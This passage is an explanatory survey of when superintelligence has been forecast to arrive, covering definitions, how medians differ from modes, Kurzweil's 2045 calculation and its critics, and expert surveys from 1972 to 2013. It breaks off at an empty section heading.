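# Forecasts of superintelligence: why so many fell near 2045, and how progress has moved them

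## What the forecasts predict and how they are stated

Forecasts of superintelligence estimate when artificial intelligence will greatly exceed the best human minds in nearly every intellectual field. Computer scientists, inventors and, more recently, full-time forecasters have published such estimates since 1950, usually alongside estimates for an earlier step, AI that matches people. For about two decades, forecasts have repeatedly fallen in or near 2045. The inventor Ray Kurzweil chose 2045 in 2005 as the date for what he calls the Singularity, and large surveys of AI researchers later produced dates within a few years of it. Since 2025, some forecasters have moved to much earlier dates, including 2027.

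Two people can both name 2045 and be predicting different events. One may mean a machine that can do an accountant's job, and the other a radical transformation of human life. Even if they mean the same machine, one may be giving the most likely year for its arrival and the other the year by which the odds that it has arrived reach 50%.

### Human-level AI, superintelligence and the singularity

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the loosest of the terms. Roughly, it means AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work, and nearly everyone who uses it sets the bar somewhere else. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a report on a standing panel of AI experts and proven forecasters, has a demanding version. The system must be on sale. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional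 at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. And it must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. (A footnote to the same report has a different bar, the top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks.)

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, uses a four-part definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that includes robotics. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that follows AI closely, criticises this definition as both too strict and too lax. A system that could do most remote jobs might fail it because it lacks good robot hands. A system could also pass without being able to do those jobs, since the definition leaves out long projects and new scientific ideas.

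The big surveys of AI researchers avoid the term AGI. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) tried to capture the common idea of "human-level AI" by asking about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An earlier survey had only required a machine to do most human professions about as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues point out that this looser definition should produce earlier dates, all else equal. When Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) repeated the question in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, they told respondents to ignore tasks in which being human is essential, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption. HLMI would therefore exist if machines could do all the work, even if people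 still did most of it.

The same surveys contain a second question, about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents put FAOL decades later than HLMI, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know why. People cite both answers as forecasts of AGI. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI progress, gives the 2023 survey's AGI median as "2047 or 2116, depending on the definition".

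Superintelligence is a higher bar than any of these. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the usual definition, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. HLMI requires machines to beat human workers at everything, but the margin can be small. The AI Futures Project tries to quantify the difference. Its Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of mental work. Its superintelligence is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional. It isn't obvious how anyone would measure that, but the two milestones are clearly separate.

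The time between human-level AI and superintelligence is a separate forecasting question. Bostrom describes the fast case, an intelligence explosion, in which a machine designs a smarter version of itself, that version does the same, and each round takes less time than the last. Because of this possibility, some forecasters now track a narrower milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 simulations, the step from SAR to superintelligence sometimes takes months. In other runs, the explosion stalls until more computing power is available. A date for human-level AI can therefore serve as a date for superintelligence only if the forecaster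 also argues that the second follows quickly.

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity is Near*, defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He borrows the word from mathematics and physics as a metaphor and does not expect rates of change to become infinite. Because the definition concerns what happens to people, no test of a machine could settle whether the singularity has arrived.

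Both the press and specialists sometimes blur these targets. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* introduces its subject as "Superintelligence or AGI" and then presents an expert panel's forecasts as a timeline for superintelligent AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six different things a "timeline" can refer to, including a system with some given capability, a point of no return after which human decisions no longer matter, and the death of everyone. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) mixes such targets in its history of member Daniel Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI. His entry for November 2020 is based on a remark about the point of no return, and his entry for November 2023 on a question about automating 99% of fully remote jobs. Both events may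 well happen close to the arrival of AGI, but neither meets the group's definition of it.

### Medians, modes and long tails

A careful forecast spreads probability over all the years in which the event might happen and leaves some for the possibility that it never does. To estimate this distribution, Grace and colleagues collect three points from each researcher. Half of the researchers, for example, give the years by which they think the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. Grace and colleagues then fit a smooth curve (the cumulative curve of a gamma distribution) to the three points. The height of the curve at any year is the chance that the event has happened by then.

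The year where the curve reaches 50% is the median. The single most likely year, where the curve climbs most steeply, is the mode. They are often different years, which is easiest to see with numbers. Take an invented forecaster who, at the end of 2026, gives some AI milestone these chances:

| Year | Chance it happens then | Chance it has happened by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 10% | 15% |
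| 2029 | 15% | 30% |
| 2030 | 12% | 42% |
| 2031 | 8% | 50% |
| 2032 | 6% | 56% |
| 2033 | 5% | 61% |
| 2034 | 4% | 65% |
| 2035 | 3% | 68% |
| 2036–2040 | 10% | 78% |
| 2041–2060 | 12% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | – |

The mode is 2029 and the median is 2031. The forecaster passes the 10% point during 2028 and doesn't reach the 90% point until the end of 2060. The milestone can't arrive before 2027, so the early side has only a couple of years to hold probability, while the late side can trickle on for decades. All of that late probability counts when one looks for the halfway mark, and it drags the median to the right of the peak. (An average date would be no help, since there is no way to average in "never".)

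Suppose the forecaster now sees a one-in-five chance that some obstacle will delay the milestone until after 2060, and changes nothing else. Every yearly figure up to 2060 shrinks by a fifth. The mode, or most likely year, is still 2029, now at 12%. But the running total is only 40% at the end of 2031 and doesn't pass 50% until 2034, so the median moves three years later.

Real forecasts have this shape, sometimes to an extreme degree. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085 for an AI that could do all of an AI company's coding. (Lifland has since replaced these figures.) Going from 10% to 50% took five years, while going from 50% to 90% took more than fifty. Part of the reason, according to a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, is that growth in computing power and in the number of researchers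 is projected to slow over time, so the same uncertainty about how much progress is still needed spreads over more calendar years.

Confusing the mode with the median can make a forecast seem to have changed when it hasn't, or to have changed more than it has. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was named after a year that its writers thought especially likely, though they weren't confident in it. When the group released a new model that December, several newspapers compared the old mode with new figures based on medians and reported a large delay. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI did move later, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but counting from 2027 makes the delay look about a year longer. The group concedes that the mistake was easy to make, since it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Some of the coverage also used the date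 the model produces when every input is set to its median value, which can differ quite a bit from the median of many simulated futures.

"Median" also refers to two different calculations. Grace and colleagues average everyone's probability curves and find the year when the averaged curve reaches 50%, so the result depends on each person's uncertainty as well as their middle date. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the experts' answers in order and reports the middle one.

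Some forecasts give a date but no probability. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, examines a prediction by the AI company Anthropic and finds it unclear how likely the company thinks it is. Some of the wording ("we expect") suggests better than even odds, but not all of it does. Comparing such a date with a median forecast requires guessing what probability was meant.

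### Forecasts with conditions attached

Most published forecasts are also conditional, but people tend to leave out the condition when they quote the date. The invented forecaster above could express the same opinion as "2031, if no obstacle turns up" or as "2034".

In the researcher surveys, the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so a war or pandemic that wrecked research for twenty years would not prove the answers wrong. The FAOL question has no such instruction, which is another reason to be careful when comparing the two.

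The Forecasting Research Institute asks about AGI in two parts. Panelists first give the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They then give the year they expect this to happen, assuming it does. If a panelist answers 80% and then gives 2060 as the median year, their overall probability of AGI by 2060 is half of 80%, or 40%, and their unconditional median is some years later. A headline that reads "experts expect AGI by 2060" would leave out the panelists' first answer.

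A third condition, that nobody deliberately slows down, has become important in 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that their group had been unclear about it. The group's supporting documents implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed none. According to the update, all of the group's forecasts from August 2026 onward assume that progress is as fast as is technically feasible. The November forecasts from Lifland and colleagues also assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

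That is a reasonable thing to forecast, and perhaps more useful to someone deciding whether to slow down, but it makes the forecasts harder to score. If governments or companies paused development in 2027 and no superhuman researcher appeared, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong. The change also means the group's numbers from before August 2026 are not strictly comparable with the later ones.

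### Where the dates come from

The dates come from four kinds of sources. Individuals such as Kurzweil argue for a date of their own. Survey researchers ask hundreds or thousands of specialists the same questions and pool the answers. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect predictions from many users and publish a continually updated aggregate. Modellers choose something they can measure, such as computing power or test scores, estimate the level a milestone requires, and project when that level will be reached.

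Even a model, which sounds the most objective of these, depends on judgement. The AI Futures Project writes that only some of its model's inputs rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Katja Grace, who leads the researcher surveys, would prefer trustworthy quantitative models where they exist. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, she defends collecting guesses by arguing that policy already depends on somebody's guess about the future, and she treats the survey dates as rough estimates.

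In *The Singularity is Nearer*, his second book on the subject, Kurzweil expects the Singularity around 2045 and describes it as people merging with AI and extending their minds many millions of times over. He has long predicted human-level AI for 2029, when he expects a machine to pass a strict version of the Turing test by conversing in text indistinguishably from a person. He also seems to expect superintelligence before 2045, since the publisher's description on the book's jacket puts it in the 2030s. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he rules out the early 2030s as the date of the Singularity because the expansion of human intelligence will not yet be profound enough.

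The survey medians near 2045, by contrast, are for HLMI, which is a kind of human-level AI. The 2023 survey's median of 2047 is therefore for a different event from Kurzweil's 2045, though the dates are only two years apart. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is 2029, 18 years before the survey's. HLMI is a stricter test than conversation, which may explain some of that gap. It is puzzling that forecasts of such different events, from people using such different methods, landed so close together.

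## Early predictions and how Kurzweil calculated 2045

Kurzweil's 2045 forecast followed a line of predictions that goes back to 1950. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes. A machine could meet that standard by fooling three interrogators in ten, which is a much lower bar than the strict test Kurzweil has in mind for 2029.

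Turing based his date on estimates of the memory and programming time required. He thought a machine could play the game with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage (roughly 125 megabytes), a tenth of the lowest estimate for the brain. He also calculated that about sixty people could write the software in fifty years if they programmed at his speed and discarded nothing. Ordinary personal computers had that much memory by about 2000, but nobody had written the software.

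### Predictions from the 1960s

In 1965 the economist Herbert Simon, who had helped write some of the first AI programs, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. This remark is more famous, but Minsky maintained that he was misquoted, so it is poor evidence of what he believed.

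Neither man derived his date from a measurement. Programs had begun to prove theorems and play board games, and both men seem to have expected other abilities to follow at a similar pace.

The statistician I. J. Good was the first to describe the intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities, including designing machines. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one before 2000. He based his argument on brain science, because he believed that designers would first have to understand human thought better. He offered a theory of how groups of neurons store meaning and memory, adapted from the work of the psychologist Donald Hebb. The theory might help someone build the machine, but it doesn't include a rate of progress,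 so it can't be used to predict a date.

Simon's deadline passed in 1985 and Good's at the end of the century. By the early 1990s, the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

### Measuring the brain in computer instructions

Calculating a date requires something that grows at a known rate towards a known target. John McCarthy, who gave the field of AI its name, didn't think there was any such thing. He thought existing computers were already good enough and that the missing ingredient was theory, joking that human-level AI would take 2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins. Nobody can predict theoretical breakthroughs like theirs by extending a trend.

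His student Hans Moravec came to the opposite view in the early 1970s, while trying to make a mainframe see in stereo. The machine was hopelessly slow even for that. If one small part of the nervous system's work needed far more power than researchers had, then computing power was the thing to track. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, looks back on how his own dates changed:

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second needed | What he expected |
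|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | About ten years, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo program |
| Late 1970s | Not restated | About twenty years, in a supercomputer, with spending like that of the weapons laboratories |
| Mid-1980s, for *Mind Children* (1988) | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s, for *Robot* (1998) | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

Over a quarter of a century, Moravec's expected date moved later by more than forty years. This was partly because estimates of the brain's computing power grew, but more because he stopped expecting anyone to pay for a huge machine and instead estimated when a cheap one would be powerful enough.

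Moravec's later estimates of the brain's computing power start from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It was unusually well understood, and robotics researchers had already written programs that did a similar job. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives the arithmetic. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

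Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does about as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. He checked the estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the power he estimated for a human brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of about one thirtieth, which was consistent with the estimate. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and a different guess would have been consistent with a different estimate of the brain's power.

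Moravec had better evidence for the growth rate. He found, from data on 150 machines built since 1900, that computing power for a given price had doubled about every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and roughly every 12 months in the late 1990s. If that trend continued, hardware for humanlike robots would be cheap in the 2020s. But in *Rise of the Robots* he expected robot brains of this power to start rivalling human intelligence only by 2050.

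The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used the same hardware trend to make a bolder prediction in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. To keep the deadline from receding, he added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge defined the singularity as the creation of superhuman intelligence, which might come from computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. Kurzweil used the word for the later transformation of human life, so the two men's expectations differed less than their dates did.

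Vinge acknowledged that the hardware target was uncertain. At a 1992 workshop he described, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's computing power. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case the shortfall might be a factor of ten billion. At one doubling every 18 months, closing that gap would take about fifty years. Vinge also expected many false starts in software, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had far exceeded the brain's power.

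Bostrom made the most careful version of the argument in the 1990s. He used Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the low estimate for the brain. For the high estimate, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, which gives about 10¹⁷. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 reached 1.5 × 10¹². If their speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the low estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the high estimate between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom made "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would need about fifteen years to learn enough about the brain's basic principles to copy them in software. From these estimates, he outlined a case for superintelligence in the first third of the 21st century.

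Hardware improved as Bostrom had predicted. In a postscript from October 2005, he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed 10¹⁴ operations per second, but that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In 2008 he explained that he had only meant to present the case for an early date, and that, all things considered, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

These forecasts aren't really independent, though they all point to the early 21st century. Vinge cites Moravec for the hardware trend, Bostrom uses Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, and Kurzweil's calculation starts from Moravec's analysis of the retina.

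### The 2045 calculation

Kurzweil's 2005 book gives three estimates of the computing power needed to reproduce what the brain does. Moravec's estimate, based on the retina, is about 10¹⁴ calculations per second. A simulation of part of the hearing system, scaled up to the whole brain, gives about the same figure. A simulation of a patch of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, gives 10¹⁵. To be conservative, Kurzweil uses 10¹⁶. (Copying a particular person's mind, neuron by neuron, would take about 10¹⁹.) He rounds the human population to ten billion, so the total for all human brains is 10²⁶ calculations per second.

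Kurzweil argues for the date in only a few paragraphs, on pages 135 and 136 of the Viking hardcover. (AI Impacts' reconstruction of the argument cites pages 119 and 120, evidently from a copy with different page numbers.) He expects $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. He puts the world's yearly spending on computation at $100 billion in 2005 and expects it to reach $1 trillion by 2030. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so the computers built in one year would have a capacity of 10⁹ × 10¹⁷, or 10²⁶, calculations per second, which equals the capacity of all human brains combined.

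Since he considers this too early for the Singularity, he moves forward to the mid-2040s, when he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and does the same multiplication:

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Yearly spending on computation | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| New capacity built in a year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Capacity of all human brains | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
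| New capacity compared with all human brains | Equal | A billion times greater |

This is what Kurzweil means when he writes that the intelligence created in 2045 will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today.

Kurzweil argues that even a large error in his estimate of the brain's computing power would change the date little. He calculates that the Singularity would come only about eight years later if the true figure were a thousand times higher, and about fifteen years later if it were a million times higher. The delays are short because he assumes that computing power grows exponentially, so his date depends almost entirely on the rate of growth.

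### How fast computing would have to improve

Spending is the same in both columns of the table, so the entire billionfold increase comes from cheaper computing. A factor of a billion is about 30 doublings, so computing per dollar would have to double every five to six months over the 12 to 15 years between the early 2030s and 2045.

Nobody had measured a rate that fast. Moravec's fastest figure was a doubling every 12 months. Kurzweil wrote that the power of information technologies was doubling about every year, or growing by a factor of a billion in thirty years. At that rate, a billionfold increase starting in the early 2030s would take until the early 2060s.

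Kurzweil expected growth to be faster than steady doubling because he believed that the doubling time itself was shrinking, as it had in Moravec's data, with each generation of technology helping engineers to build the next. In an appendix to the book, he fits an accelerating curve to twentieth-century computers, but it doesn't match the numbers in his calculation. On the curve, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second in about 2026 and 10²⁶ in about 2049, an average of one doubling about every nine months. The calculation in the main text uses a cautious date for 10¹⁷, the early 2030s, which is several years later than on the curve, but reaches 10²⁶ in 2045, four years earlier than on the curve. This is why the growth rate in between is so high. Kurzweil also says that a brain estimate a billion times too low would delay the Singularity by about 21 years, yet his calculation covers the same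 billionfold increase, from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶, in 15 years at most.

If the fitted curve were right, this would be a quibble, since it would only move 2045 to 2049. The more serious question is whether prices have followed the curve, and Kurzweil has supplied numbers that help to answer it. In an interview for Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said that one constant dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and 135 billion in his latest data. That is about 54 doublings in a little over eighty years, or one every 18 months. (He called it a 75-quadrillionfold increase. His two figures give about 19 quadrillion, but the doubling time is nearly the same either way.)

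At 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, $1,000 buys about 1.35 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second. In 2005 Kurzweil had expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ by around 2020, so the hardware of 2024 was several years late and still about 70 times short of his forecast. Reaching 10²⁶ for the same price would take another 39 doublings, or one every six and a half months to get there by 2045. At one doubling a year it would happen around 2063, and at the average pace since 1939, in the early 2080s. Spending ten times as much would replace only a little over three of those doublings.

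These comparisons are rough because a "calculation" on a modern AI chip isn't quite the same as one on a 1939 relay machine. But no reasonable adjustment would shorten the doubling time from 18 months to six. Kurzweil also told his interviewer that the trend is "an absolutely straight line" on a logarithmic graph, which means a constant doubling time, but the 2045 calculation needed the line to bend sharply upwards.

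In 1998, Bostrom thought Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, had little predictive value more than about fifteen years ahead, whereas Kurzweil was extrapolating forty years. Other critics, such as the physicist Theodore Modis, argued that growth which looks exponential usually turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve. Kurzweil agreed that every individual technology levels off, but expected a new one to take over each time, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. He also pointed out that the laws of physics allow far more computing than his forecast requires. That seems right, but it shows only that 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 is possible, not when it will happen.

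### Why a billion, and whether the software would be ready

Even with perfect hardware forecasts, predicting the date of a singularity requires deciding how much computing amounts to one. AI Impacts finds Kurzweil's threshold hard to understand. If machines match the whole human race in the early 2030s, and have advantages such as accuracy and instant sharing of knowledge, it isn't clear why the profound disruption should wait until they are a billion times ahead. A billionfold lead might make sense as an upper limit, a point by which something drastic should surely have happened.

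Kurzweil places the Singularity after the arrival of human-level machines because he defines it as the stage when machines improve their own design so quickly that unenhanced people can't follow. That distinction is coherent, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should be a billionfold lead in computing power rather than a thousandfold or trillionfold one. He could have used the same argument to defend other dates. With computing power doubling every six months, a thousandfold lead would come about five years after parity, in the second half of the 2030s, and a trillionfold lead around 2050.

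AI Impacts also notes that the calculation compares a flow with a stock. It compares the machine capacity that factories add in one year with all the human brains in existence. This has little effect on the date. If capacity per dollar doubles every six months, each year's output is four times the previous year's, and all the older machines together add only a third to the newest batch. Counting them would bring the date forward by two or three months, or by one year if capacity per dollar doubled yearly.

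The objection that the software might not be ready in time matters far more. Kurzweil accepted that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", and planned to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain. Scanners were doubling their resolution every year, databases of brain scans were growing just as fast, and researchers had already built working models of a couple of dozen brain regions. He concluded that researchers would have effective models of the entire brain by the mid-2020s. AI Impacts replies that he shows software developing fast in some sense, but never measures its progress in years or compares it with the hardware, so there is no way to tell whether it would be ready in time.

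Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011 that understanding of the brain doesn't grow exponentially just because the data does. They said progress slows as scientists go deeper into a natural system, because they need more special cases and new theories to explain it. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake. The neuroscientist David Linden similarly argued that Kurzweil was confusing the collection of biological data with insight. Sequencing genomes had become vastly cheaper, for instance, while understanding of genetics had advanced slowly.

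Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain can't be as intricate as Allen suggested, because the genome that specifies it contains only about 50 million bytes of information once repetition is removed. He argued that most of the brain's apparent complexity must therefore come from simple patterns that are repeated many times and then shaped by learning. He also denied that software generally lags behind hardware. Over fifteen years, better algorithms had sped up the solution of one standard optimisation problem about 43,000 times, compared with about 1,000 times from faster machines.

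The genome argument limits how much design the brain needs, but not how long people will take to discover that design, since a short program can be very hard to find. Faster algorithms for a well-defined problem are also weak evidence about a problem that nobody knows how to define. Allen has so far been more accurate about the brain itself, since nobody had an effective model of the whole organ by the mid-2020s. But AI advanced rapidly without one. The language models of the 2020s learned from enormous amounts of text, using networks only loosely inspired by neurons, and they needed a great deal of cheap computing. Kurzweil seems to have been wrong that AI would advance through reverse-engineering the brain, but closer to right than Allen about whether software would keep up with hardware.

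### The forecast for 2029

In 1999, before he calculated the date of 2045, Kurzweil first published his prediction that AI would reach human level by 2029. In the 2005 book he supports the 2029 date by adding two estimates. He expected hardware equal to a brain to cost about $1,000 by around 2020, and the software to take about another decade. He had also bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029.

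The 2029 forecast requires much less powerful hardware than the 2045 one. A human-level machine doesn't have to run on $1,000 of equipment, and a large company can spend millions of times that, so the missed price target for 2020 only slightly weakens the forecast. Its weak part is the guess that the software would take a decade, which depended on the brain models that didn't arrive.

In the 2024 interview, Kurzweil recalled that a conference at Stanford had discussed his forecast soon after he made it. By his account, about a thousand people came and agreed that human-level AI would happen, but on average they estimated it would take a hundred years. He still predicted 2029 for both the Turing test and AGI, which he described as a computer that can do anything a human can do, and said it would probably come sooner. He also said he had based the date on a requirement of about a trillion calculations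 per second, one ten-thousandth of the figure in his 2005 book. By that standard, $1,000 of hardware was already more than enough in 2024, and only the software was missing.

When asked whether he still predicted 2045, Kurzweil answered, "I'm sticking with that prediction." He talked about people connecting their brains wirelessly to computers in the cloud, so that extra thoughts would appear without the wait to type a question into a phone. He didn't return to the billionfold calculation to explain the date.

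## Surveys from 1972 to 2014 and explanations of the cluster

Kurzweil's date would be easier to trust if other experts had arrived at it without his arithmetic, and surveys are the obvious place to check. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a catalogue of such polls, has more than a dozen entries from between 1972 and 2013. The best known is a survey of four groups of experts, which Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Seven other polls came before it or overlapped with it:

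| Year | Who answered | What they put a date on | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI (reported by Donald Michie) | A computing system with adult human intelligence | 50 years away (2022) |
| 2005 | 26 contributors to reports on new technologies (William Bainbridge) | The power and knowledge to build a machine equivalent to the brain | 2085 |
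| 2006 | Participants in AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College | Machines that simulate every aspect of human intelligence | More than 50 years away (after 2056) |
| 2007 | 888 people online (Bruce Klein) | AI surpassing human-level intelligence | Between 2030 and 2050 |
| 2009 | 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence | A machine passing the Turing test | 2040 |
| 2011 | 35 people at a conference of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford | A machine that can replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 |
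| 2011–2012 | 20 of the 37 experts whom Alexander Kruel interviewed | AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2035 |

Most respondents to Michie's poll expected human-level AI to take 50 years or more, which doesn't fit the familiar story that early AI researchers were wildly optimistic. One expected it in 10 years, 17 expected it in 20, 19 in 50 and 25 in more than 50. (Müller and Bostrom print these numbers as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably head counts.) Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that almost three quarters of the respondents could still be right. Simon and Minsky seem to have been more optimistic than most of their colleagues, at least by 1972. The median is imprecise because respondents apparently had no option between 20 and 50 years.

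The polls of 2005 and 2006 produced the latest dates. Few of Bainbridge's respondents worked in AI, according to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*. At AI@50, fewer than one in five respondents expected a full simulation of human intelligence within 50 years, while 41% said it would take longer and another 41% said it would never happen. The organisers also asked when people would understand the brain's basic mental steps well enough to simulate human thought. About half of the answers were within 50 years, so many participants apparently expected this understanding to come long before a full simulation. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* notes the researcher Luke Muehlhauser's concerns that many respondents were probably students and that some may have thought the question was partly about consciousness.

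In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) also asked the AGI-09 attendees about other milestones. The median forecasts were 2030 for AI doing as well as a third-grade pupil and 2045 for Nobel-quality research. Some respondents expected AI to do such research before it passed the Turing test, because research wouldn't require imitating human quirks.

Asking experts about past progress, rather than for a date, can produce a much later forecast. The economist Robin Hanson informally asked roughly ten AI experts how far their own subfields had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. About half said 5% to 10% of the way, and almost nobody said more. AI Impacts calculates that, at that pace, most fields would need more than 200 years to reach human level.

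### Müller and Bostrom's survey of four groups

Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to about 550 people between November 2012 and May 2013. They used the looser definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) that Grace and colleagues later replaced, under which a machine only has to match a typical person in most professions. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, assuming that science continued without major disruption. These are the medians:

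| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
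| Everyone | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall median of 2040 is misleadingly early. Three of the four groups had medians of 2048 or 2050, but the AGI group supplied 42% of the replies and pulled the overall median earlier. AI Impacts' catalogue lists 2040 as the median for the most cited authors, when their median was 2050. This seems to be a copying error, since all three dates in its entry match those for all respondents.

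The medians also exclude anyone who answered "never". Seven people did so for the 50% date and 28, or 16.5%, for the 90% date. If Müller and Bostrom had counted these as very late answers, the median for the 90% date in particular would have been later.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom asked separately how soon superintelligence would follow HLMI. Respondents estimated the probability that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and within 30 years. The overall medians were 10% and 75%. The AGI group gave higher medians, 15% and 90%, and the most cited authors gave lower ones, 5% and 50%.

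Adding the delay to the date for HLMI gives a rough date for superintelligence. If the chance rises steadily between the second year and the thirtieth, the overall answers reach 50% about 19 years after HLMI:

| Group | Even odds of HLMI | Delay until even odds of superintelligence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 2048 | 24 years | 2072 |
| AGI | 2040 | 15 years | 2055 |
| Greek association | 2050 | 27 years | 2077 |
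| Most cited authors | 2050 | 30 years | 2080 |
| Everyone | 2040 | 19 years | 2059 |

Even the most optimistic group's date for superintelligence is ten years after 2045. Adding the median arrival date of HLMI to the median delay probably gives dates that are too early, because both the arrival and the delay have long tails. A fuller calculation uses the survey's overall answers, joins its points with straight lines and treats the arrival and the delay as independent. It gives slightly less than a 25% chance of superintelligence by 2045, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2060s. People who cite this survey as support for superintelligence in the 2040s are using its date for human-level AI.

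### The rolling horizon

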